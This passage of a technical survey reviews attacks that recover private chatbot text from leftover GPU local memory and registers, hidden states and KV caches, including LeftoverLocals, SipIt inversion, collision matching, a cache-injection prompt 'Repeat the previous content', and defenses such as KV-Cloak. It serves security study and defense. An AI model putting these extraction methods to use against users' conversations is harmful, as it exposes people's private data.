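Someone who captures the true vector can repeat the calculation and read "Paris" only if they also have the matrix. Anyone can download the matrix of an openly available model.

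### What the LeftoverLocals experiment captured

Sorensen and Khlaaf ran WizardLM 7B, an openly available chat model with about 7 billion weights, in llama.cpp on the Radeon RX 7900 XT. A second program on the same computer, which had no special privileges, eavesdropped by repeatedly running a kernel that copied the contents of local memory. The leak also worked between containers, which are isolated environments that let several users share one machine.

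Each copy yielded about 5.5 MB, which is all the local memory on the card. The researchers say this adds up to 181 MB per query. That seems to be the total for one pass through the model, which has about 33 layers, since 33 × 5.5 MB is about 181 MB. One pass produces one token, so a long reply would expose much more.

The eavesdropper first has to identify the model. About 2.5 MB of each copy was weights, or roughly 80 MB over all the layers, which is less than 2% of the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought this was enough to recognize an openly available model, but they assumed the matching would be straightforward and did not report testing it. The assumption is reasonable, because a few hundred exact weights would almost never match an unrelated model by chance. Exact values could in principle also distinguish a fine-tuned model from its parent, which Lin and colleagues' layer averages could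 not.

The eavesdropper then looks for the input to the last layer, a vector of 4,096 values. According to Sorensen and Khlaaf's conference slides, this layer's matrix has 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns, or 131 million weights, which is far too much to capture from local memory. An efficient kernel loads the whole vector into local memory because it reuses the vector for every row. Compute units do not share local memory, so each one that works on the layer probably has its own complete copy. This may be why the eavesdropper could use a small, fast kernel that copied only part of local memory.

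To recognize the last layer, the researchers looked for a 4 KB block of floating-point values with zeros on either side. They report that this pattern identified the layer nearly every time, though it would probably need adjusting for other models and GPUs.

### The size of the vector

The 4 KB figure is probably wrong. At 4 KB, each of the 4,096 values would take up one byte, which is too small for ordinary floating-point formats. The matrix-vector routines in llama.cpp's *ggml-opencl.cpp*, an older version of the program's OpenCL code, read the vector as 32-bit numbers, so it would take up

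4,096 × 4 bytes = 16,384 bytes = 16 KB.

The researchers also give the matrix's size as 128 MB, which again fits one byte per value. In the q5_0 format it would be about 90 MB. They may have counted values and reported them as bytes. Their replacement routine could have used a different format, but a 16-bit vector would still take 8 KB.

The mistake does not undermine the result, since a 16 KB vector still fits easily in a compute unit's 64 KB of local memory. A 300-token reply would then require 300 vectors, or about 4.9 MB. This is less than the card's total local memory, although the eavesdropper has to collect the vectors one token at a time.

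The vector's size matters more on GPUs with less local memory and for larger models. On a GPU with 16 KB of local memory per unit, the vector would fill it, so a kernel would probably load the vector in pieces. Llama 3.1 405B has a vector of 16,384 values, which would fill all 64 KB at 32 bits per value.

### Duplicate, missing, wrong and similar tokens

Sorensen and Khlaaf describe four kinds of error in the recovered text:

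- **Duplicate tokens** appear when the eavesdropper's kernel runs twice before the model has computed its next token, so it captures the same vector again.
- **Missing tokens** occur when the eavesdropper's kernel does not run right after the last layer's kernel, and another kernel overwrites the vector.
- **Wrong tokens** appear when the eavesdropper mistakes other data for the vector, as in the last column of the table, where the result is "bread".
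- **Similar tokens** appear when part of the vector is wrong. The damaged copy in the table gives "London" instead of "Paris", because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows in the matrix.

In the researchers' example of a similar-token error, the eavesdropper wrongly recovered "Facebook" in a text that also mentioned Google and Amazon. Such errors are harder to notice than nonsense words because the sentence still reads well but may now be false.

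Random selection may also explain some of the similar tokens. Chatbots often pick the next token at random according to the probabilities. The true scores in the table correspond to a probability of about 62% for "Paris" and 37% for "London", so a chatbot that picked this way would write "London" more than a third of the time. An eavesdropper who always chose the highest score would get "Paris" even when the chatbot wrote "London", and even with a perfect copy of the vector. The researchers do not say whether their chatbot picked tokens at random.

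Wrong tokens could come from the model's earlier layers. After llama.cpp has read the prompt, it processes one token at a time, so many multiplications in those layers also use a vector of 4,096 values, and one of these vectors could resemble the last layer's input. Inverting vectors from deeper inside a model is a separate problem with its own methods.

An eavesdropper could probably remove most duplicates, because two identical vectors almost certainly come from the same step. When the model repeats a word, the second vector is normally different because the conversation is longer. Missing tokens cannot be recovered, but they do not prevent the recovery of later tokens, since each vector is enough to recover its own token.

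### How strong the evidence is

In their original announcement, Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the result as "high fidelity" and show one recorded conversation, with the chatbot and the recovered text side by side. They say that long replies contained only a few noticeable errors. The recording is good evidence that the method works, but the researchers do not report how many tokens they recovered correctly or how many conversations they tried.

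The experiment also used a modified version of llama.cpp. The original matrix-vector routine did not load the vector into local memory, so the researchers replaced it with their own. They argue that their version follows normal practice for fast GPU code. This is a fair point about GPU software in general, but the recorded attack did not work on the version of llama.cpp that people were using.

In the older llama.cpp code, the original kind of routine reads the vector from global memory and leaves at most 32 running totals in local memory for each token's score. Each total is a sum of known weights multiplied by unknown vector values, so it gives one equation. Finding 4,096 unknown values takes at least 4,096 independent equations, or the totals from at least 128 tokens. Sorensen and Khlaaf mention that a more complex approach using linear algebra would give the same result, and this may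 be what they had in mind. They did not demonstrate it, and rounding errors in the totals could make it difficult.

llama.cpp's code has changed since then. The developer lhez (2025), in *opencl*, added a tiled matrix multiplication that uses local memory, and the project accepted it in July 2025. It is for 16-bit and 32-bit weights rather than quantized ones. The change makes it more likely that an unmodified copy of llama.cpp leaves tiles of weights and inputs in local memory, but it does not show that the program now loads the last layer's whole vector there.

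The eavesdropper's kernel also has to run at the right moment, once for every token. The GPU is usually idle for a moment at this point, while the host computer picks the next token and prepares the next pass, and this probably helped in the experiment. On a busy GPU, the eavesdropper would have fewer chances to run its kernel, since other programs' kernels could fill the gap.

Servers with many users usually process several conversations together, so the last layer multiplies its matrix by many vectors at once. The software would then probably load tiles containing parts of several users' vectors, and the eavesdropper would also have to separate them. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed a single interactive chat and did not test such servers.

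The published attack would not work on a private model, because the eavesdropper would not have the output matrix. If the private model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public matrix might be close enough to recover much of the text, though no one appears to have tested this.

The researchers demonstrated the recovery on one language model running on one graphics card. Their wider tests covered 11 devices, some of which have since received fixes, but used marker values instead of a chatbot's data.

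### Data left in registers

In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found a similar leak in registers. They tested a MacBook Air with the M1 chip, an iPhone X, a GeForce RTX 2070 and a Samsung Galaxy A52 with an Adreno 618 GPU. On GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, a kernel could read values that an earlier kernel had left in the registers. All three companies reproduced the problem. Sorensen and Khlaaf had seen only zeros in the local memory of a newer NVIDIA card, the RTX 4070, so an NVIDIA GPU that clears its local memory may still leak through its registers.

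This leak is harder to use than LeftoverLocals. Ordinary GPU programming languages did not expose the old values, so the eavesdropper had to supply modified machine code. The amount and order of the leaked data also varied by GPU.

| GPU | Readable data | Order of the data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Adreno | Up to 256 values per thread, including intermediate results | Mostly preserved | Part of an image network's first layer |
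| Apple | Up to 128 values per thread, including intermediate results | Shuffled, with no visible pattern | Screen contents, but no neural network data |
| NVIDIA | Only values that a kernel had written to global memory, from half of each group of 32 threads | Preserved in runs of 16 values | Part of an image network's first layer, and GPT-2 tokens |

The restriction on NVIDIA cards matters less for neural networks because PyTorch and tinygrad, a smaller framework, ran each layer as a separate kernel. Each layer therefore had to write its output to global memory for the next layer to read, and the eavesdropper could read it there too.

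### An image network's first layer

The first neural network test used a small classifier for images of 28 × 28 pixels. Its first layer slides eight filters over the image, and each filter produces 576 values. Each filter's output looks like a processed version of the image, so even part of one output can show what the image contains.

On the Adreno GPU, Pustelnik and colleagues recovered up to 44.4% of a first-layer output from a single run of the network. This percentage matches 256 of the 576 values from one filter:

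256 ÷ 576 = 44.4%.

The whole layer produces 8 × 576 = 4,608 values, so the same 256 values are about 5.6% of its output. Because they come from an intermediate step, they differ slightly from the final output, but parts of the picture are still clearly visible in the researchers' example.

On the NVIDIA card, the eavesdropper received strips of 16 values in an unknown order. Each filter's output is 24 values wide, so strips from neighboring rows cover some of the same columns. The researchers joined the strips whose overlapping values were most alike, since neighboring rows of a picture usually look similar. They show the rebuilt image but do not measure how closely it matches the original.

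### Reading GPT-2's tokens

The language model test targeted GPT-2, an openly available model that OpenAI released in 2019, running in tinygrad on the RTX 2070. The researchers used the model's first step rather than its last. GPT-2 replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers from a table and adds another list that represents the token's position in the text. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the text can be up to 1,024 tokens long, so the sum can be only one of

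50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168 lists.

Anyone with the public model can calculate lists of values in advance. An eavesdropper then compares the leftover values with these lists to find the token and its position.

A single value is not enough to identify a token. The 51 million lists contain about 39.5 billion values, but a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, so many lists share values. A run of 16 values is almost certain to be unique, and the NVIDIA card leaks strips of this length. A token's 768 values produce up to 24 such strips, any one of which could identify it, so the eavesdropper can miss most of the data and still recover the token.

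Pustelnik and colleagues report 100% accuracy, with no wrong or missing tokens, but not how many tokens they tested or how long the texts were. The only time they give for building the lookup table is eight minutes, for the first 30 positions, so the test texts may have been short. Covering all 1,024 positions would take about 34 times as many entries. The lookup algorithm printed in the paper keeps only one token and position for each value, so it would lose more matches as the table grew. The perfect score is plausible for short texts, but it doesn't show that the same program would work on a long conversation.

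Matching took 22.5 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply would take about three hours. The eavesdropper can do this work later on another computer. The method could probably be much faster, because comparing a short strip with 51 million lists is not a large task for modern hardware.

The first layer has two advantages over the last one. Its input includes the user's prompt as well as the chatbot's reply, and it shows the token the chatbot actually wrote, even if the chatbot chose it at random. Someone who could read both layers could use the first to correct errors in the text recovered from the last.

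Pustelnik and colleagues argue that the attack would work on models of any size, since all language models begin by replacing tokens with lists of numbers. The argument is strong for models such as Llama 3.1, which do not add a position list at this step, so an eavesdropper would have to compare the leftover values with about 128,000 lists instead of 51 million. But the researchers did not test a larger model or a data center GPU. Like Sorensen and Khlaaf, they also assumed that the eavesdropper had the exact model.

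The two experiments measure success differently, so their results are hard to compare. Pustelnik and colleagues report a perfect score for a simple model on a test of unknown length, while Sorensen and Khlaaf show a realistic chat with a larger model but report no score. We can't tell from either result how much of a typical conversation an eavesdropper would recover.

### Work since 2024

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or refuted either text recovery. The clearest extension of the register result is AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a security notice published in August 2024 and last revised in February 2026. In it, AMD confirmed that many of its GPUs have the same type of flaw, including the Instinct MI300X, a data center GPU. AMD had listed its Instinct GPUs as unaffected by the global memory leak it disclosed in 2025, so protection in one kind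 of memory does not guarantee protection in another.

AMD describes the leaked data as leftover pixels and does not report recovering anything from a language model. It has added an operating mode that clears registers between processes and stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time. The mode is off by default because AMD expects it to reduce performance.

More recent attacks on chatbots running on a user's own computer have mostly used side channels, which give clues to what a program is doing through effects such as timing, whereas leftover memory contains the data itself. The attack in *SLAC* (2026) used an M1 chip's CPU to observe which parts of a shared cache the GPU was using. On two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, its accuracy reached 94.8% for keywords in the input and 88.9% for the tokens of the reply. Sorensen and Khlaaf's study lacks such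 figures, and those from *SLAC* do not show how accurate LeftoverLocals was, because the method is completely different.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the host processor's cache rather than the GPU. The processor looks up the text for each new token in the tokenizer's table. Different tokens use different parts of the table, which leaves faint traces in the cache. A program running on the same processor core can measure these traces, group similar ones, and use a language model to work out the most likely text. The researchers report recovering the meaning of replies from several local chatbots, including OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer.

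The eavesdropper does not need to know the model in advance but must be able to send it prompts to learn which traces correspond to which text. The attack would still work on a GPU that cleared all its local memory and registers, because the table is in host memory.

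## Theory and experiments on turning cached values and activations into text

Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered text from the last step of a language model, and Pustelnik and colleagues recovered it from the first. Most of the data a conversation leaves behind comes from the layers in between. Besides the KV cache, a dump may contain hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Since 2025, several teams have shown that someone who has the model's weights can usually recover the text from hidden states, often word for word. Researchers had thought this was impossible for deep layers, because each layer blends information from many tokens.

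### How keys and values depend on the text

Each layer receives one vector per token, with 4,096 values in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. As Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shadow in the Cache*, the layer multiplies the vector *xᵢ* of the token at position *i* by two matrices of learned weights to get that token's key and value:

kᵢ = Rᵢ Wₖ xᵢ and vᵢ = Wᵥ xᵢ.

*Wₖ* is the key matrix and *Wᵥ* is the value matrix. *Rᵢ* rotates pairs of numbers in the key by angles that depend on the position *i*, which is how Llama and many other models represent word order.

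In the first layer, *xᵢ* comes straight from the table that turns tokens into vectors. The key therefore depends only on the token and its position, and the value depends only on the token. If a word appears ten times in a conversation, the first layer stores the same value vector ten times. Anyone with Llama 3.1 8B can calculate the first-layer value of every token in its vocabulary in advance, and the whole list takes up

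128,256 tokens × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 263 MB.

Deeper layers are different because of attention. For each token, the layer calculates a weighted sum of the values of that token and all earlier ones, and adds the result to the token's vector. From the second layer on, the vector for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one in "savings bank", so no fixed list covers every possibility. But a token's vector never depends on later tokens, so someone who already knows the first nine tokens of a text can ignore everything after the tenth when working it out.

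### Matching a key against a vocabulary

For example, a tiny model might have four tokens, vectors of three numbers and keys of two. Its key matrix turns a vector (*a*, *b*, *c*) into the key (*a* + *b*, *b* − *c*). At the second position in the text, the model rotates the key by 90 degrees, which turns (*p*, *q*) into (−*q*, *p*). Someone might find a slightly inaccurate first-layer key, (−1.1, 1.9), for the second token of a conversation.

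| Token | Vector | Key before rotation | Key at the second position | Distance from the found key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2.28 |
| cat | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | **0.14** |
| sat | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 1.10 |
| dog | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | 1.42 |

The token is almost certainly "cat". For a deeper layer, the attacker would run the model on the known beginning of the text followed by each candidate token in turn, and compare the resulting keys in the same way.

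Solving the equations backward would not work here. Even the exact key for "cat" gives only two equations for three unknowns, and the vector (1, 1, 0) satisfies them as well as (0, 2, 1) does. Matching works because no token has the vector (1, 1, 0). The same problem arises in Llama 3.1 8B, whose keys give 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns.

### The injectivity theorem

Matching can only work if different texts produce different numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost every model of the usual design, two different prompts never give the same hidden state at the last token. This property is called injectivity.

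The theorem covers models in which each token draws only on earlier ones, as in GPT and Llama. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and components that are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. If *s* and *s′* are different prompts, *θ* stands for the trained weights and *r* is the last token's hidden state, then with probability one

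r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because every component of the model is.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. A dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on the curve.
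3. Find one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass this token's vector straight through will do. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first token that differs. The function is therefore not zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights thus give the two prompts different states with probability one. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but cannot squeeze a region with volume onto a thin curve, so training does not create collisions either.
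5. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Someone could build a model that is an exception to the theorem. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same vector, swapping them in a prompt changes nothing. The theorem as stated also covers plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train large language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

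*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that language models are not strictly invertible, because many of their components give the same output for different inputs. This is compatible with the position of Nikolaou and colleagues, because the objection concerns arbitrary vectors as inputs and they consider only sequences of tokens. In the tiny model above, for example, the key matrix sends two different vectors to the same key, but only one of them belongs to a token. The 2026 paper accepts that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted.

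### Recovering the text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers the text from start to finish. It needs the weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. At each position, SipIt adds a candidate token to the text recovered so far, runs the model up to that layer and compares the resulting hidden state with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, it keeps the token and moves to the next position.

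For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most

20 × 50,257 ≈ 1 million trials,

although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. SipIt usually needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates first.

In a test on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ninety of the prompts were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token, but took over an hour per prompt. An older method that searches for a whole prompt at once recovered none.

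The theorem also implies that the last token's state alone identifies the entire prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. With only that state, an attacker can't check the tokens one by one.

### Rounding, noise and quantization

The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much, and computers store numbers with limited precision. A simple count shows that the guarantee cannot hold exactly for rounded numbers. A hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B in a 16-bit format has

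4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

Choosing one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so a single 65,536-bit state can distinguish arbitrary sequences of at most about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, so some long prompts must share a final state, though most of these would be gibberish. The limit does not affect SipIt, which has 65,536 bits at each position to identify one token.

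Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in practice by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, about 5 billion pairs for each model. No two states were closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The distance probably grows because many prompts end in the same token, such as a period, and earlier tokens have had little influence after one layer. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. In Gemma 3 1B, this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

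Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the right text from noisy states if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the closest pair of candidates. In the tiny model, the two closest keys are 1 apart, so any error below 0.5 leaves the right token's key nearest. The error in the example was 0.14.

Quantizing the weights did not help hide the text. Rounding them to 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distances in all three models tested. The researchers say the distances more than doubled, though their figures for 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B show increases of about 80% and 50%. SipIt recovered every token in 50 ten-token prompts from both 4-bit models, taking about 9 minutes per prompt for Llama and 2 minutes for Mistral. These tests rounded only the weights. A server that also rounded its cached values to 8 or 4 bits would add a different kind of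 error.

### Experiments on hidden states

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had already published a similar search in *Hidden No More*, without the theorem. Their attacker was a company that runs part of a model for someone else, so it had the weights and hidden states. An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

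The researchers could not require an exact match. GPUs add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on that order, so two runs of the same text can give slightly different states. They therefore accepted the first candidate whose total difference from the observed state was below a threshold, which they had set using 50 other prompts. If no candidate passed, they chose the closest one. They used a language model to rank tokens by likelihood, tried the most likely first, and needed about 100 candidates per position. A 50-token prompt took about two minutes.

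The experiments covered 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, at six depths from layer 1 to layer 26. The attack recovered every Gemma prompt perfectly at every depth. It recovered every Llama prompt perfectly up to layer 16, and 99.7% of them at layer 26. The mistakes came mostly from unexpected line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, where a likely but wrong token passed the threshold before the search reached the right one. A few tests on prompts longer than 200 tokens gave similar results.

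In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted all the tokens at once. They ran placeholder vectors through the model, repeatedly changed them to bring the resulting states closer to the observed ones, and then replaced each vector with the nearest token. This worked for shallow layers but became unstable in deep ones. For deep layers, they described each token's vector as a mixture of 4,096 basis vectors and adjusted only the proportions, a method they call Token Basis Selection.

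The table shows their results for 479 short prompts on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The token score combines the share of original tokens recovered and the share of recovered tokens that are correct.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct adjustment | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Direct adjustment | 6% | 88 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48% | 83 |
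| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4% | 56 |

These scores are well below those of Thomas and colleagues, probably because of the method. Dong and colleagues ruled out searching for the right sequence of tokens because it would take too much compute, but an attacker who solves one position at a time needs little. Gradient-based methods can also do better. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports recovering 73% of texts exactly from last-layer hidden states with its baseline settings and 96% with its high-accuracy settings.

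Dong and colleagues' tests on long texts are still the most extensive. They recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a token score of 87. Many errors replaced a word with a similar one, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and the LeftoverLocals experiment also produced similar tokens. They did not recover any of the long prompts exactly with Llama 3, but they exactly recovered about half of the long programming prompts with Qwen2.5-Coder. The method also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, but needed about ten times as much memory and seven times as much computing time.

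### Without the exact weights

Dong and colleagues also considered an attacker who has hidden states but not the weights. The attacker first checks whether the target is based on a known public model. The researchers trained small networks to recognize the hidden states typical of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the networks assigned adapted models to the right family almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' fingerprint identifies a model's family from its weights.

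Knowing the model family helped much less with recovering text. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3 to imitate the hidden states of a medical version, then applied Token Basis Selection. The token score was at most 43 on mental health questions, compared with more than 90 when they attacked Llama 3 using its own weights.

A translation model trained on about 9,500 prompts and the target model's hidden states for them did better. It reached a token score of about 82 on health questions of around 1,000 tokens. It did not produce meaningful text for programming questions, which were unlike its training data, and it sometimes left out whole sentences. To train such a model, an attacker would also need the target's hidden states for thousands of known prompts.

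Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), a different team from the one behind *Shadow in the Cache*, studied systems that spread a model's layers over several computers. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, they report accuracies above 90% for two attacks and typically above 50% for a third that worked under tighter constraints.

### Experiments on the KV cache

Keys and values are not hidden states, and those of Llama 3.1 8B have only a quarter as many numbers each, so neither the theorem nor the experiments above settle whether they identify the text. Luo and colleagues tested this directly on seven models and 1,000 real conversations. Their attacker was a cloud company with access to the KV cache and a copy of the model's weights. They tried three attacks:

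- **Inversion** solves the key and value equations backward.
- **Collision** matches cached data against candidate tokens, as in the tiny model above.
- **Injection** loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content."

The table gives BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A score of 1 is perfect, and text scoring below 0.1 is no better than random text. For collision, the three numbers are for the first, middle and last layers.

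| Model that wrote the cache | Attacker's model | Inversion, first layer | Collision, simple rule | Collision, tuned rule | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Same | 1.00 | 0.45, 0.77, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same | 1.00 | 0.88, 0.79, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Same | 0.06 | 0.78, 0.67, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 0.07 | 0.87, 0.65, 0.76 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62 |
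| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Same | 0.23 | 0.92, 0.55, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.64 | 0.89, 0.26, 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.09 |

Inversion worked on LLaMA 7B because its key matrix is square, which gives as many equations as unknowns. Most newer models have shorter keys, so they give fewer equations than unknowns. Inversion still worked on Llama 3.2 1B, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a key matrix with a high rank relative to the model's vector size. This explanation doesn't fit the model's dimensions. Its keys are a quarter the length of its vectors, the same proportion as in Llama 3.1 8B, where inversion failed. Inversion also failed on Llama 3.2 3B, where the proportion is a third.

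Collision with the simple rule often went wrong because it accepted tokens too early. It compared candidates in batches of 256, in order of likelihood, and accepted any whose distance was more than three standard deviations below the batch's average. About 0.135% of wrong tokens pass this test by chance. If the right token is 64th in line, the chance that none of the 63 before it passes is

0.99865^63 ≈ 0.918.

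At that rate, an attacker would recover a 50-token prompt without errors only about 1.4% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold by feeding known text to the model and measuring the distances for right and wrong tokens. With the tuned threshold, recovery was nearly perfect whenever the attacker had the exact model.

Luo and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned model, a case the on-chip memory studies left open. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the public weights were close enough to recover much of the text from the first and last layers. Recovery from the middle layer was poor, and tuning the rule made it worse.

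Attacking Llama 2 7B with the weights of LLaMA 7B failed completely. The two models have layers of the same shape, although the researchers describe the failure as a difference in architecture. The weights differ because Meta trained the models separately, so a model of the right size is useless to the attacker if its weights are unrelated to the target's.

Collision needs the cache from only one layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B is 4 KiB per token instead of 128 KiB for all layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary took about two seconds and scored 96% as high as searching all of it.

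### Defenses

Thomas and colleagues tested whether disturbing the model would protect its hidden states. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. The text scores are ROUGE-L at the most vulnerable layer; ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording survives in the right order. To shuffle the states, they rearranged both the order of the tokens and the numbers within each state.

| Change | Text score, normal states | Text score, shuffled states | Model's performance |
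|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Slight noise in the token vectors | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random vector before the text | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

Noise strong enough to ruin the model still left most of the text recoverable from unshuffled states. The attack also perfectly recovered at least 97.6% of prompts from states that were only shuffled, because each state still depends on the tokens before it, and the attacker can cancel out the shuffling within a state by sorting its numbers. Only the combination of shuffling and slight noise hid the text without harming the model, and the researchers warn that a better attack might defeat it.

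*Hidden No More* also proposes Cascade, which divides the tokens of a text among several computers so that no single computer has all the hidden states. Dong and colleagues tested quantization, dropout (randomly switching off some values), noisy token vectors and differential privacy, which adds random noise in calibrated amounts. None of the four fully prevented text recovery, and stopping the translation attack required noise that badly damaged the model's answers.

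Luo and colleagues designed a defense for the KV cache called KV-Cloak. It scrambles each block *K* of cached keys, and each block of values, as

K′ = S P (K + A) M.

*S* and *M* are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns, *P* shuffles the tokens in a new random order for every block, and *A* is a secret mask that lets the server recover the order later. The scores of all three attacks fell below 0.1, and the model's accuracy on two standard tests barely changed. Scrambling 1 GB of cache took 15 milliseconds, compared with three seconds for ordinary encryption in the same test. Differential privacy did much worse. Even at a setting that cut Llama 3.1 8B's reading comprehension score from 0.71 to 0.03, the collision attack could still recover nearly all the text from the last layer of LLaMA 7B.

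Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out KV-Cloak's secrets, but this is doubtful for the smallest block size. Their formula for the number of steps with 16-token blocks gives

(16² × 128 + 16 × 128²) × 16! ≈ 6 × 10^18.

If each step is one simple operation, a single data center GPU could finish the search in about a day. With blocks of 32 or 64 tokens, the search would be far too large to complete.

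KV-Cloak is also meant to protect caches that a server moves out of the GPU to other storage. The GPU has to undo most of the scrambling before using the cache, and some of the secrets are built into the weights in its memory. A dump of that memory could therefore contain both the readable cache and the weights needed to interpret it.

### When the model can read the cache itself

An attacker who can load a stolen cache into the right model may be able to have the model repeat the text, without inverting the cache. In Luo and colleagues' injection attack, the model's answers had an average BERTScore of 0.58. The attack is much less accurate than collision, but it takes only one answer and no search. It needs the cache from every layer and failed when parts were missing. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the cache of its fine-tuned version about as well as its own. Xu and colleagues' phone study showed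 that such answers can include invented details.

The attacker may not even need a copy of the model. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* includes a test in which the server did all the computation. The paper's testing framework, LLAnalyzer, ran llama.cpp's server with an optional feature that saves conversations, including the model's cached state, so that users can continue them later. One user saved a conversation containing a random secret code. A second user, with a different valid password for the service, then asked the server to restore that conversation.

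The server restored the first user's conversation for the second user in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. It checked that the second user could use the service, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that user. When the second user asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the secret in 126 trials.

| Model | Conversations restored | Secret repeated |
|---|---|---|
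| Gemma 4 E4B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Phi-4's low figure is little protection, because the server had still handed over the conversation and a more persistent user could have asked again in different words. The server had saved the data in this test on purpose, so it was not leftover memory, but the result shows that someone can get text out of a cache while understanding very little about it.

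### From a raw dump to text

In all the inversion studies, the researchers computed the tensors themselves, so they knew the model, the layer, the number format and the position of every token, and their data was complete and undamaged. Someone with leftover data would first have to find the cache in the dump and identify the model. No one appears to have published a recovery of a conversation from a raw GPU dump. Xu and colleagues came closest, but they worked from a phone app's memory.

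Matching requires a copy of the model, but if the dump includes the weights, the attacker could use those, even for a private model. Missing blocks would be a bigger problem, because each state in a deep layer depends on all the tokens before it. If another user's data has overwritten one 16-token block in the middle of a conversation, the attacker would have to guess its contents before continuing, and there are about 10^82 possibilities.

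The first layer avoids this problem because its values do not depend on other tokens. An attacker who found one of vLLM's 16-token pieces of first-layer values could identify the tokens from that piece alone by comparing each vector with the 263 MB list of all possible values. The corresponding keys depend on position, so they should show where in the conversation the piece belongs. The comparison could also help find the cache, since unrelated data would almost never match the list so closely. None of the studies tested recovery from such fragments.

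## Surveys and field reports on deployed devices and serving software

The inversion studies started from clean copies of a model's tensors. Researchers have separately tested whether ordinary devices and unmodified programs leave such data where a stranger could read it. They have mostly used markers, which are known values that one program writes and another looks for. Markers can reveal a leak without anyone having to rebuild a model or a conversation.

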